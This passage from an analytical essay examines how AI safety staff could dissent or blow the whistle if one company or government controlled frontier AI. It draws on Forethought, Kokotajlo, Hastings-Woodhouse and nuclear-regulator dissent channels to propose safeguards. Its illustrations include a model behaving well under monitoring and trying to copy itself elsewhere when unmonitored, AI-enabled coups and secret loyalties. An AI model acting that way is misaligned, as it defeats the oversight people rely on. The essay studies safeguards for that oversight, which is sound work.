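| Cash rewards | Poorly for now | Fines under AI laws are too small to fund a worthwhile reward |
| Bans on retaliatory dismissal | Moderately | The gains were in physical safety, where inspectors can confirm a report |
| Lists of known whistleblowers | Well for what can happen, poorly for how often | Famous cases are unusual, and silent people are missing |
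| Rotblat and Sakharov | Well for the effects of secrecy and a sole employer, poorly for how common dissent is | Two exceptional men, one in wartime and one under a dictatorship |

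## What changes when one company or government controls frontier AI

When one actor controls frontier AI, a dissenter can lose more than the chance to do the same work elsewhere. Rotblat went back to a university, but Sakharov was sent into exile. What else a dissenter can lose depends on whether the controller also has power over courts, regulators, borders or the press, which differs a great deal among the four forms of single control.

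### One company far ahead

A company with an unbeatable lead has little reason to care where a departing researcher goes, because nobody can use what she knows to catch up.

A safety employee may have more leverage when her company has a narrow lead than when the labs were level, because a company that is six months ahead has a lot to lose from someone who can help competitors catch up. She loses that leverage once the lead is secure, which is probably also when the company's models are most dangerous.

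A company that alone controlled frontier AI would have no formal power over the people a whistleblower might warn, but they would find it harder to judge her claims. At present, if someone at OpenAI reports that a model hides its reasoning, safety staff at Anthropic or Google can look for the same behaviour in models of similar strength. If the other labs were two years behind, their staff might not find the behaviour in their own models even if the report was true. A very rich company might also gain informal influence over officials, especially if their departments relied on its models.

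### A government project

An openly run, government-owned lab might protect its critics better than OpenAI does now, because most civilian federal staff in the United States have broader rights to speak about dangers than SB 53 gives staff of private labs.

But a government project set up for national security would almost certainly be classified, which would remove most of this protection. The researcher could take her evidence only to approved recipients, such as an inspector general. If she resigned, she could say she disagreed but not what she had seen. Even if she knew exactly which test had failed, her public explanation would have to be as vague as Mrinank Sharma's letter. The state might also treat a job offer from a foreign lab as a security matter and stop her from leaving the country.

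The approved recipients may not help a whistleblower either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, explains why in an April 2025 essay for the group, *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He expects even a private company to tell the White House about its most advanced systems. If the company didn't tell the president and an employee blew the whistle, the president might be alarmed and shut the project down. If the president already supported the project, his first thought about the whistleblower would be "Traitor!" The White House could then discredit her, and Kokotajlo doubts that any other part of government could stop the project without the president's approval.

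Kokotajlo's account seems too pessimistic about Congress, which controls the money. He mentions that the Manhattan Project hid from Congress partly because its leaders feared losing their funding, so they evidently thought legislators could stop them. But legislators can use that power only if somebody tells them what is going on. Kokotajlo says he is not confident in his account, and a president might equally welcome a warning that the project was about to fail.

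### Companies that need one government's permission

Suppose several companies still build frontier AI, but everyone who works on it needs a government clearance. Most researchers would notice little change, because they could switch employers as long as they kept their clearances. A company that ignored its safety staff would still lose some of them to competitors.

The researcher would keep her leverage over her employer, because she could move to a more careful company if it skipped tests. She would have little leverage over a government that was pressing all the companies to skip tests, since she would meet the same pressure wherever she went. The government could also keep her out of every lab by withdrawing her clearance.

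Safety staff at the other companies would have models good enough to check her claims. But they would need clearances too, so they might not want to agree with her in public. When Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks backed Jacob Coxon's warning, they risked their jobs at one company, but under this arrangement they would have risked being unable to work on frontier AI anywhere in the country.

### An agreement not to hire objectors

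An agreement between companies would weaken the position of a safety employee who speaks out or resigns the least. Courts and journalists would stay independent, and competitors' staff could still check her claims. A competitor might even want to publicise them. She would mainly lose the chance to move to another frontier lab, so her employer would no longer have to worry about a competitor gaining from hiring her.

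Companies also have a reason to cheat on such an agreement, since each benefits from quietly hiring someone valuable. Some lab would probably have broken the rules to hire Jan Leike. Few labs would quarrel with competitors over a little-known safety researcher, so the agreement would work best against people who already had little leverage.

| Form of control | Resigning | Moving | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
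| One company far ahead | Hurts the employer less as its lead grows | Jobs in AI, but none at the frontier | Courts and press stay open, but few outsiders can check a claim |
| Classified government project | Secrecy rules limit what she can explain | No frontier job at home, and possibly no way to take one abroad | Approved recipients only |
| Companies needing clearances | Hurts the company, but hardly affects the government | Possible until the government withdraws her clearance | Competitors' staff can check, but may be afraid to agree |
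| Agreement not to hire | Hurts the employer, but no frontier rival gains | Outside the agreement only | Largely as now |

In all four cases an objector can lose the chance to do the same work elsewhere, and her employer no longer has to fear that a frontier rival will hire her. If only one project has frontier models, she also loses peers who can check her claims, but she keeps them if several companies still have such models. A company can dismiss her, but making her evidence secret, refusing her a passport or prosecuting the journalist who prints her story requires the powers of a state, or a great deal of influence over one.

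### Forethought on a single Western project

Forethought, whose research note on a single Western AGI project is the source of some of these distinctions, also thinks critics would be weaker under one project because it would have no competitors. Rival companies sometimes compete on safety by examining one another's systems and publishing safety research to look more responsible. A safety researcher at such a company can tell her managers that her work will win customers or embarrass a rival, whereas in a single project she would have to persuade them that it is worth doing for its own sake.

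She might also be one of very few people able to notice the worst kinds of abuse. Forethought worries that someone could train a model with a secret loyalty, so that it appears to serve everyone but actually serves one person or group. Such a loyalty would be easier to hide with fewer independent experts to examine the models.

A single project would remove the race between Western labs, and with it some of the pressure to neglect safety. Forethought expects some benefit from this, but perhaps not a large one. Teams inside one project can still race each other, and regulation could slow several labs down without merging them.

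The effect on the race with China is less clear. If the United States combined the computing power of all its labs, it might get far enough ahead to slow down at the most dangerous point. But China might respond by merging its own labs, and a large American project might become slow and bureaucratic. A government that had created the project to beat China would also find it politically hard to pause.

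Forethought concludes that centralising AI development is "probably net bad" because it concentrates power, but stresses how uncertain this is. It thinks the difference between a well-run and a badly run project matters more than the number of projects. It says it could be wrong if, for example, governments fail to regulate several labs well, only a single project can protect its models from theft, or China lacks the chips to speed up.

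One of these doubts, about how likely misaligned AI is to cause a catastrophe, matters especially for safety staff. The note puts the chance below 10 per cent and says that a higher figure could outweigh its concerns about concentrated power. Someone who shares Hubinger's higher estimate could agree that a single project would weaken its critics and still prefer one, if she thought it would slow AI development. So the claim about critics is better supported than the verdict on centralisation, which depends on several guesses about China and the likelihood of each kind of disaster.

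### When AI does the research

Safety staff could also lose their leverage while many labs still compete. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who wants to seize power has so far needed many people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse illegal orders. If AI systems that obey a small group can do this work, the group no longer needs the people who might refuse.

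If AI can do a researcher's job as well as she can, her employer loses almost nothing when she leaves, and a rival has no reason to hire her. She would then have no more leverage with ten competing labs than with one. With ten labs, though, staff at the other nine could still check her warning.

By late 2026 the labs had automated a lot of coding but much less of the rest of their work. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. The company later said that its model Claude led about a quarter of the work of building its next models (KSL, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*). Before June, OpenAI's AI agents ran for less total time than its human researchers worked. By mid-August, the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research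 acceleration* (2026).

Running time is a poor guide to how replaceable the researchers are, because people directed most of this work. High-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output, and people still decided whether to scale up, pause or release a model. But agents are getting better at working alone. Among tasks that would take a person two to four hours, they completed 46 per cent without human help in October, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents still failed or needed human help on almost two-thirds of these longer tasks.

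Inventing new methods seems harder to automate. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked recent frontier models to discover a training technique as good as one from a human paper the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. This is an early result based on a single technique, and labs may have stronger unreleased models. But it suggests that losing its best researchers would still hurt a lab's work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so these researchers may not have long to use whatever leverage they have.

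Partial automation can even make some people harder to replace. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic once Claude was writing much of the code. Suppose a change takes eight days to write and two to review. If half the reviewers quit and review time doubles, the total rises from 10 days to 12, or 20 per cent. If agents cut the writing to 0.8 days, the same walkout raises the total from 2.8 days to 4.8, or 71 per cent.

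Safety staff benefit from this only if the lab treats their approval as a necessary step. Unlike a serious bug, which can stop a training run, a skipped safety test usually doesn't stop any work, at least at first. Managers who find safety review too slow can shorten it or give it to another model.

A lab may also need its staff's opinions to support its safety claims. In February 2026 Anthropic judged the risk of its model Opus 4.6 automating research to be very low. The model had already reached the top of most of the company's tests of autonomy, so the judgement rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. If those 16 had disagreed, Anthropic would have had trouble defending its conclusion. But a company can easily choose 16 people who will agree with it, and it will need staff opinions less if it develops harder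 tests.

Automation could also reduce the number of people who know what is happening. Kokotajlo points out that automated research needs fewer people than Google's secret projects of the 2010s, such as its censored search engine for China. He guessed in 2025 that a new capability typically existed for three to nine months before the public heard of it, and expected leaders to keep the most powerful systems secret for longer. Only a few dozen people might then be responsible for working out whether those systems could be trusted.

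With so few people informed, a real danger is more likely to go unreported. In the earlier example, the chance that every informed employee keeps quiet is 0.5 per cent with fifty employees, 8 per cent with 24, and 35 per cent with ten. The company would also find it easier to work out who had talked. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a plan to embed outside evaluators with access like that of its internal risk teams, which would mean more people know. Anthropic could presumably withdraw that access later.

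### Whether closing off exit strengthens voice

Hirschman described a declining school that lost the parents best able to criticise it, and OpenAI may have had the same problem with its safety staff in 2024. If Anthropic and other rival labs had not existed, some of the staff who left would probably have stayed and kept arguing, and OpenAI's managers would have heard more criticism.

However, an employer can dismiss a researcher for complaining, while a state school can't easily expel a child because the parents complain. When one actor controls frontier AI, the researcher can't do the same work anywhere else, so leaving is harder and dismissal is a worse punishment. Yet it is no harder for the controller to dismiss her. Dahl and Knepper's findings on harassment suggest that people in this position complain less.

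Critics who stay may have little influence. According to Kokotajlo, OpenAI's safety staff were already marginal, so keeping them would have helped only if someone with power had listened to them.

Single control would also change who works on frontier AI. At present, graduates worried about AI safety can choose the lab they distrust least, so they probably gather at some labs and avoid others. In a single project they would work alongside everyone else and might influence colleagues they would never otherwise have met. But some would refuse to join a project they considered reckless, and the controller could decline to hire the rest.

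Hirschman's argument that people speak up more when they can't leave holds for a project whose critics are hard to fire and whose managers have to answer them. Sakharov had some of that security for about a decade because the Soviet Union valued his work. Staff with something like academic tenure might have it too. If the controller can fire anyone it likes, staff who can't go elsewhere are more likely to keep quiet than to speak up.

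### What less racing would do for safety staff

Managers often refuse safety requests because a competitor might overtake them. OpenAI's executives reportedly prioritized shipping on time when two employees warned them about poor monitoring. A single controller would have no domestic competitor, so it could agree to more testing at less risk to itself.

This could make up for the leverage that staff lose. In the bargaining example, a researcher with no rival lab to join could only win a concession that set her lab back by at most 1, and the testing she wanted would have set it back by 8. If most of that 8 came from the risk of falling behind, the setback would shrink once the rival disappeared. She would get the testing if it fell below 1, but not if it fell only to 2.

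Delays may already disrupt a lab less than managers fear. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power used for certain training and experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but researchers used more for other models, which offset about 85 per cent of the drop. A lab can evidently hold back one model and keep most of its chips busy, so the restriction may do little to slow its research overall.

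A single project would still have reasons to hurry. A president might want results before an election, and a project created to beat China would be in the race that Forethought describes.

Less competition helps safety staff if competition was the main reason managers refused their requests, and if no foreign project takes the competitor's place. It won't change the minds of managers who refused because they thought the danger was imaginary.

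### Universities, charities, journalists and foreign labs

Even with only one frontier project, a researcher who resigned would have places to go, as Rotblat did. Universities and charities could give her work and a platform, and journalists could publish what she told them. Some safety researchers would also accept lower pay in exchange for independence, so the loss of a second frontier employer would matter less to them than to most of their colleagues.

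But these institutions can't easily replace a rival lab as a check on her claims. METR could criticise Anthropic's reliance on a survey because the company had described its reasoning in a risk report. If a project published nothing, METR would have no reasoning to examine. University researchers could study any weaker models available to the public, but they might learn little about the strongest ones.

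Foreign labs would have the expertise to assess the researcher's warning, but she could not consult them without raising suspicions about her motives. If a Chinese lab confirmed that an American project was dangerous, many Americans would assume the lab was trying to slow the project down. Foreign governments may still learn more than the domestic public does. AI Futures Project notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Soviet knowledge of the project did not help Americans who might have objected to the bomb.

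Outside institutions can therefore do much of what a rival would do under a private monopoly, if they can see the models and the company can't cut off their access over findings it dislikes. They can do much less if the state classifies the evidence, and very little if it also controls the press.

### Rivals founded by people who left

A researcher's departure can also make the danger worse. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. If Coxon is right that Anthropic largely started the latest race, their freedom to leave OpenAI created some of the pressure that now makes safety staff want to leave. Nobody knows how fast OpenAI and Google would have moved without Anthropic, but a well-funded new competitor probably had some effect.

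Each additional lab also adds a chance that someone will build a model nobody can control. Suppose three labs each have an independent 5 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that at least one does is about 14 per cent. A single project would be safer as long as its own chance stayed below that, even if its managers heard less criticism and took more risks than those at any of the three labs. But labs use similar methods and make similar mistakes, so their chances aren't really independent. If the three always succeeded or failed together, their combined chance would be only 5 per cent, and merging them would not reduce the risk in this way.

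This is a good reason to doubt that more labs are always better, and a researcher considering founding one should take it seriously. But it doesn't show that dissent would be effective under a single controller. Someone can believe both that her objections would count for less under a single controller and that the world would be safer overall.

The objection also applies less to people who join an existing rival. Leike, for example, strengthened a competitor, but mainly in safety research. Such moves may do more good than harm if rivals gain mostly safety knowledge, but the opposite may be true if they gain the former employer's commercial secrets.

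### A few irreplaceable people

A single project might depend so heavily on a few people that they could insist on changes even if they had no rival to join. Secrecy could make them harder to replace. If only thirty people may see the strongest model, a capable outsider would need to get a clearance and then learn how the system works before replacing one of them.

The effect of a resignation would depend on how the project came about. A project formed by merging several labs would have several experts in most subjects, so a single resignation would hurt it less than it would have hurt the original lab. A company that had pulled ahead using methods nobody else understood would depend much more on the people who invented them.

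Irreplaceable staff have leverage only if they are also willing to leave. The OpenAI staff who threatened to quit in 2023 had an offer from Microsoft, and without one many might have hesitated. Some AI researchers have since become rich enough to manage without another job, but recruits to a government project on ordinary public pay would not have that security.

A small group of staff could still force a single controller to give way if they shared an objection, could afford to leave, and acted while the controller was in a hurry and neither colleagues nor AI could replace them. The staff who know most about building the models are most likely to be in that position. Safety staff would probably need their support, because a controller that wanted to go faster might welcome the safety staff's resignations.

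## Safeguards for dissent inside a single project

Most safety staff are replaceable and not rich, so under a single controller they would depend largely on its rules for protection when they object. No one rule could replace everything a rival lab offers a dissenter, but several together might replace much of it.

### Hastings-Woodhouse's proposals

In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) assumes that the US government has taken direct control of AGI development and asks how to make the project less dangerous. The paper takes no position on whether such a project should exist.

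Staff and contractors would have a dissent channel, a formal procedure for contesting a decision and getting an answer. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel that must resolve disagreements, since the most serious ones would probably be technical and experts could investigate them. Many official channels only make sure that leaders hear about a disagreement. A surrogate could present the case for someone who wanted to stay anonymous. The law would protect anyone who reasonably believed that their disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This standard would be easier to meet than the usual American test of "a substantial and specific danger".

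Any member of the technical staff, however junior, could also order an immediate halt to a training run. A designated senior colleague would carry out the order and stay away from the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The researcher might then have an hour to justify the halt to the project's compliance and risk-monitoring teams. If those teams found the threat credible, they would report it to a senior official and a board within a few more hours. Longer halts would need approval from more senior people.

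The board would consist of technical experts under civilian leadership, and Congress would give it the power to forbid the training or internal use of a model. At each major checkpoint, the technical teams would have to argue that continuing was safe, and a supermajority of the board would have to agree. On a board of seven with a two-thirds rule, three unconvinced members could stop the project from continuing.

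A researcher could then win by persuading three people out of seven, even if her managers would be glad to see her go.

### How the NRC handles a differing professional opinion

Hastings-Woodhouse's main model for the dissent channel is the Differing Professional Opinions process at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear power plants. The NRC created it in 1980, a year after the meltdown at Three Mile Island, according to POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a 2020 review of dissent channels at six federal agencies. In a handbook for staff, the NRC (2023) sets out these steps:

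1. **Submission.** An employee normally tries to settle the matter informally first. If that fails, she fills in a form explaining which established position she disputes, why, and what could happen if the agency keeps it. She can also suggest panel members. A programme manager has ten working days to decide whether the case qualifies, and may spend another ten trying to broker an agreement.
2. **Panel.** Three people normally review the case, including one from her list. The chair is a senior manager or adviser, usually from another office, and can't be her supervisor. As far as possible, nobody on the panel should have helped to form the disputed position. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her, interviews people, and reports within 75 working days.
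3. **Decision.** The head of the office that produced the disputed document, or a deputy, decides within 30 working days and gives reasons. The panel's conclusions are not binding.
4. **Appeal.** She has 15 working days to appeal to the agency's executive director for operations or, for some offices, to its commissioners. Their decision is final. Contractors can't appeal.

The 2023 targets were 135 working days for a decision and 77 for an appeal. Including the time allowed for filing the appeal, a case could last ten and a half months without anyone missing a deadline. In a 2008 case, NRC records show that an employee objected on 6 October to the way the agency was closing a long-running reactor safety issue. The panel reported the following March, and the decision came in late May.

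The decision is the weakest step, because the person who makes it runs the office whose work is in dispute. The panel isn't fully neutral either. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Decision Making* points out that an objector can nominate only one member of a panel of at least three, so her sympathisers will never form a majority. An AI project could borrow a method from commercial arbitration, in which each side picks one member and those two pick the chair.

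At the NRC, a manager or the programme manager can also act as a surrogate for the author of a case, submitting it unsigned and passing messages back and forth. According to the handbook, this may not always protect the author's identity, because the public can request agency records. The process doesn't accept fully anonymous cases.

In March 2026 the NRC cut its target for deciding on an objection from 135 working days to between 11 and 21. Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) explains that reviewers will now work on a case full-time, and that a screening tool will rank objections by their importance for safety. Congress and the president had pressed the agency to work faster. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025) had also recommended quicker decisions and ways to end some cases early.

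An AI project would need reviews about as fast as the new ones, since a lab could train and start using a model within ten months. But a screening tool gives its designers a lot of power over which objections get a proper review. The change also shows how easily a government can alter such a process. The NRC's is set by an internal directive, and officials could use the same power to shorten reviews for bad reasons.

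### Use, outcomes and retaliation at the NRC

Staff rarely use the process. The NRC (2014) counted 28 cases over the previous ten years, of which 24 had led to a decision. It surveyed the 12 objectors who still worked there, and nine replied. All nine said management had heard their views, eight felt they had been treated fairly, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. Six had received an award. These answers are much more positive than most accounts of whistleblowing, but the agency didn't survey objectors who had left, and it may have treated those people worst.

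Their colleagues were less confident. In an agency-wide survey, 18 per cent thought using the process could harm their careers and 46 per cent were unsure.

Results were worse for the NRC's related process, in which staff object to a document before the agency adopts it. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) describes a survey in which three-quarters of participants reported poor performance reviews after objecting. A quarter said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them, and only 32 per cent thought the agency had fully considered their views. These percentages may cover only the people who reported some harm, not everyone who objected.

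In *NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) reports that a later internal study found about five possible reprisals at the NRC in three years. Lochbaum, a longstanding critic of the agency, adds that only 68 per cent of its staff in 2015 felt able to raise any concern without fear of retaliation. The study also includes a 2016 survey in which 100 per cent of objectors reported negative consequences, but Lochbaum acknowledges that the 100 per cent could be a single person.

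None of these surveys shows how often an objection changed a decision. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison 2018), an internal NRC review, gathered more than 400 complaints about the two processes. Objectors mostly complained that the processes didn't work well, and the managers who decided cases mostly complained about the effort involved. Many of the people Harrison interviewed agreed that the NRC should keep both processes even if no objection ever changed anything, because staff deserve a formal hearing. That is a decent reason for a regulator to have a dissent channel, but an AI project would need its channel to stop dangerous work.

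The NRC also has the advantage of reviewing reactors that other organisations build, whereas an AI project's managers would be judging objections to their own product. NASA is a closer comparison because it flies what it builds. According to POGO, NASA added a process for resolving dissent only after losing the space shuttle *Columbia* in 2003.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

American diplomats have had a Dissent Channel since the Vietnam War, but it obliges the State Department only to reply. The Congressional Research Service (2017) explains that the department's policy planning staff pass each message to the Secretary of State and a few other senior officials. The staff have two working days to acknowledge the message and 30 to 60 to send the author a substantive answer.

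*The State Department Dissent Channel*, a history by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, recounts that the chair of a staff forum objected to the channel's first instructions in 1971 because they did not require the department to act. The department then put an office in charge of the messages, but it is still not required to settle the disputes they raise.

POGO found few public cases in which dissent changed policy. In one, a diplomat's 2013 message about confusion over who was responsible for Afghanistan and Pakistan reportedly led the State Department to rethink its organisation. Another former diplomat wrote that the channel was best pictured as a shredder. Using the channel can also annoy people in power. After roughly 1,000 diplomats dissented from President Trump's travel ban in January 2017, his press secretary said they should "either get with the program or they can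 go".

The State Department manual exempts dissent messages from the review that applies to employees' public statements, so nobody can soften a message before senior officials read it. This exemption would be worth copying in a single AI project.

### Stop-work authority

Even an 11-day review is too slow if a model is escaping. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a right to halt training, based on existing practices in factories and on building sites. Anyone on a Toyota production line can pull an andon cord to stop the line over a quality or safety problem. Many construction and manufacturing firms let employees refuse hazardous work without punishment.

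American law gives some support to workers who refuse a task. In 1974, two maintenance workers at a Whirlpool factory refused to step onto a wire screen through which a colleague had recently fallen to his death. The company reprimanded them and sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. In *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980), the Supreme Court upheld a rule that forbids employers to punish people for refusing work that they reasonably fear could kill or seriously injure them. But a training run continues when an AI researcher refuses to work on it, so she needs authority over the run as well as over her own work.

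Factory alarms are also easier to check. A supervisor can inspect a badly fitted door in a minute, while it may take days to establish whether a model is hiding something. A project therefore has to decide whether training restarts if nobody knows the answer after an hour. Hastings-Woodhouse requires senior approval to prolong a halt, which suggests that training would restart by default. But in the same paper, Hastings-Woodhouse wants technical teams to make a safety case to the board before training resumes, which suggests the opposite. Keeping the run stopped is safer, though one junior employee could then delay the project until the board met. The project could apply that rule only to a short list of alarms, such as evidence that a model has tried to copy itself elsewhere.

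### Sabotage, false alarms and leaks

A foreign agent, or an employee who wanted the project to fail, could abuse a right to halt training. Suppose 500 people have the right and each raises one false alarm every five years, making 100 a year. The project would lose about 1 per cent of its training time if each halt lasted an hour, and 27 per cent if each lasted a day. Requiring senior approval to extend a halt beyond an hour would therefore prevent most of the delay a saboteur could cause this way, unless the saboteur was senior enough to approve the extension.

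An estimate of a hundred false alarms a year is probably too high. The NRC has nearly 3,000 employees, who use its two formal dissent processes about ten times a year or less. At that rate, a staff of 500 would object fewer than twice a year. Halting a run takes less effort than completing a form, so staff may do it more often, but the record of dissent channels gives more reason to worry that they will stay silent than that they will constantly interrupt work.

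A more cautious project could let staff request a halt and require the compliance or risk-monitoring team to answer quickly, which Hastings-Woodhouse offers as an alternative. The model would keep running during the review. Whether that is acceptable depends on how fast a model could get out of control, which Hastings-Woodhouse treats as unsettled. Another design would let two people from different teams order a halt together. In either case, the board, not the researcher's manager, should decide whether someone has abused the right.

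Leaks are a more serious problem for broad disclosure rights, since a detailed account of an escape could help a thief or a hostile government. The researcher could give the full evidence only to people with security clearances, while a public register recorded that somebody had raised a serious objection and how the board had voted. Foreign governments would learn from the register that something was wrong, but not how to exploit it. The public could at least tell a project with no objections from one that was hiding them.

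### Replacing the lost job

In the bargaining example, a fund could guarantee the researcher the 0.9 that a rival would have paid. Her threat to leave would be believable again, but no competitor would gain from her departure, so her employer would still refuse the testing she wants.

A guarantee that paid only after dismissal might be more useful, because it would protect someone who spoke up without encouraging critics to leave. American mining law offers a similar protection. Miners who say they were fired for raising a safety complaint can get their jobs back while the case continues, unless their claim is frivolous. A secret project might refuse to let a dismissed researcher back in, but it could keep paying her.

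Guaranteeing two years' pay to staff dismissed in disputes over safety would be cheap. A project that had 300 safety staff on $1 million a year each, and dismissed 2 per cent of them a year in such disputes, would owe $12 million a year. It would be harder to prevent the controller from withholding the money. The controller could pay into a trust in advance, and the trustee could release the pay when an independent arbitrator found a link between the report and the dismissal. If the controller was a company, the trust could also hold employees' vested equity and sell it on their behalf, so that the company could not threaten to exclude a critic from share sales, as OpenAI did.

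Some people would report a danger because they expected to lose their jobs for poor work. The arbitrator could reject reports made in bad faith or after the dismissal process had begun. Managers might also avoid a payment by keeping a critic on the payroll with nothing to do, so the arbitrator would need to treat loss of access to models as retaliation.

Unlike money alone, publicly funded posts outside the project could keep researchers' knowledge current, provided the law gave the researchers access to its models. These researchers could also check warnings from people still inside, as staff of rival labs do now. Fifty posts at $500,000 each, including support, would cost $25 million a year, which a $625 million endowment could cover with a 4 per cent return after inflation. Annual funding would be easier to arrange, but a government that disliked the researchers' findings could stop it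 the next year. The right of access matters more than the endowment, because the researchers could keep their salaries while the project refused to let them see anything important.

Rewards for whistleblowers look less promising. The False Claims Act gives them a share of the money the government recovers, but a government project can't usefully fine itself, so there would be no recovered money to share. An independent panel could award prizes from a fixed fund for warnings that proved correct, but payment would come late, and a warning that prevented an accident might be impossible to prove right.

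Legal aid would be valuable because a researcher with classified evidence needs a lawyer who is allowed to read it, and the government decides who gets a clearance. A court could keep a list of lawyers with clearances and pay them from its own budget, so that she would not need her employer's permission to consult one.

### Legislators, inspectors general, courts and foreign bodies

Congress is the most powerful recipient of a disclosure because it controls the project's money, but telling it the truth can be risky. House Science Committee staff concluded in a report that the Energy Department had removed a radiation scientist, Dr Metting, for giving legislators candid testimony. The committee was in a dispute with the department, so this is one side's account. Members of Congress also depend on staff with the expertise and clearances to understand a disclosure, and the majority party may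 support the project.

Inspectors general can demand documents and investigate complaints inside an agency. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general with technical staff for the AI project, similar to the office that audited reconstruction in Afghanistan. But POGO notes that inspectors general have a narrow remit and don't settle policy disputes. A manager could describe almost any decision to continue training as policy, which could put it outside that remit.

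Inspectors general also depend on the people they investigate. In 2019 the inspector general for the intelligence agencies judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be urgent and credible. The acting director of national intelligence should have sent it to Congress within seven days but held it back. The inspector general told the congressional committees that the complaint existed, and they obtained it after a public dispute. Trump dismissed him in April 2020. An inspector general for an AI project should be able to send reports directly to Congress.

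Judges are harder to remove, but they usually defer to the government on secrecy and can take years to decide a case. A special court could hear urgent cases in private. The court that approves surveillance of foreign agents already works this way, but it mostly hears only the government's side, so a court for AI disputes would need a lawyer to argue against the project.

Disclosing information alone to a foreign recipient is the most dangerous choice. Mordechai Vanunu, a former technician at Israel's nuclear centre, described its secret weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986. Israeli agents lured him to Rome and abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Joseph Rotblat later proposed that a treaty abolishing nuclear weapons should require each country to protect citizens who reported violations to an international authority. An AI treaty could include the same rule, but it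 would protect staff only in countries that had signed the treaty and intended to obey it.

An allied government inside the project might be a more realistic check. During the Second World War, Britain and the United States agreed not to use the atomic bomb against third parties without each other's consent. Britain consented readily, and in 1946 Congress, which had not been told of the agreement, ended most nuclear cooperation. An allied government would help a dissenter only if it had its own experts and was prepared to refuse consent.

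### One report from discovery to decision

In July 1945 the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues on the Manhattan Project signed a petition asking President Truman to consider the moral responsibilities involved before using the bomb. They sent it through official channels. General Groves's office delayed it, and Truman apparently never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima. Managers on an AI project could delay a researcher's objection in a similar way, even if the project had adopted every safeguard described so far.

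Suppose Ruth, a safety researcher, compares two sets of training logs and finds that the model behaves well while a monitor is running but tries to copy itself to another machine when the monitor is off. The controller could have kept her from discovering this difference by giving her only one set, so safety staff need a right of access that managers can't narrow for convenience.

If a member of the safety staff orders a run stopped, the colleague on duty could stall while checking with the director. To prevent this, the system could record the order and send it straight to the board.

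Within an hour, Ruth explains herself to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams. Their heads could decide the threat is not credible, particularly if the director appointed them, and training would then resume. Ruth therefore needs direct access to the board.

She also files a formal dissent through a surrogate. The official who screens cases could reject it on the grounds that the project has already dealt with the issue. A reviewer outside the project should hear appeals.

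A panel then tries to repeat Ruth's result. The director could choose panel members friendly to him or deny the panel computing time, so the rules would have to let Ruth's side choose a member and reserve enough computing time for the test.

Suppose the panel agrees with the staff member and the case goes to the board. The president could dismiss board members who are likely to side with the staff member, or leave seats empty until the board has too few members to meet. Fixed terms would help only if the courts enforced them.

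If the board orders the project to keep a run stopped, the director could still move the work to another team and rename the model. To detect this, the board would need its own inspectors in the data centres. Congress could also forbid spending on any run that the board had stopped.

The security office could withdraw Ruth's clearance at any stage. She would then lose her access to the evidence, and probably her job. The rules could require an independent judge to approve any withdrawal while a case was open, but still allow her access to be restricted at once if there was evidence of spying.

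If Ruth's report had a 90 per cent chance of getting past each of these eight obstacles, it would have only a 43 per cent chance of getting past them all. For a 90 per cent chance overall, it would need an almost 99 per cent chance at each obstacle. A separate route through an inspector general, also with a 43 per cent chance, would raise her chances to about 68 per cent. But that assumes the two routes fail independently, and a president who could dismiss both the board and the inspector general might close both at once.

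### Who pays, who enforces and who could repeal the rules

In a government project, the state would pay for most of these safeguards and could also remove them.

| Safeguard | Who pays | Who enforces | Who could weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent channel and surrogate | The project | The board | Managers, unless a statute sets the rules |
| Right to halt training | The project, in lost time | Duty officer and board | Managers, unless a statute sets the rules |
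| Protection for reasonable belief | The government, or the employer if it loses | Labor officials and courts | Congress |
| Guaranteed pay held in trust | The project, in advance | Trustee and arbitrator | Congress, mainly for future payments |
| Outside research posts | A public endowment | An independent grant-maker | Congress, or the project by refusing access |
| Rewards | A fixed public fund | An independent panel | Congress |
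| Legal aid | The courts | Judges | Congress, or officials who refuse clearances |
| Reports to legislators | Congress | Congress, through the budget | The majority party, or officials who withhold evidence |
| Special inspector general | Congress | The inspector general, with help from courts | The president or Congress |
| Special court | Congress | Judges, if officials obey them | Congress |
| Allied or international body | Its member governments | Those governments | Any government that withdraws |

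A safeguard can also remain in the rules without being enforced. The Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* describes an audit of the Energy Department, which runs the American nuclear weapons complex through contractors. In 20 years the department had punished contractors for retaliation only three times, once with a stern letter. The department depended on those contractors to do its work, as an AI project would depend on its managers.

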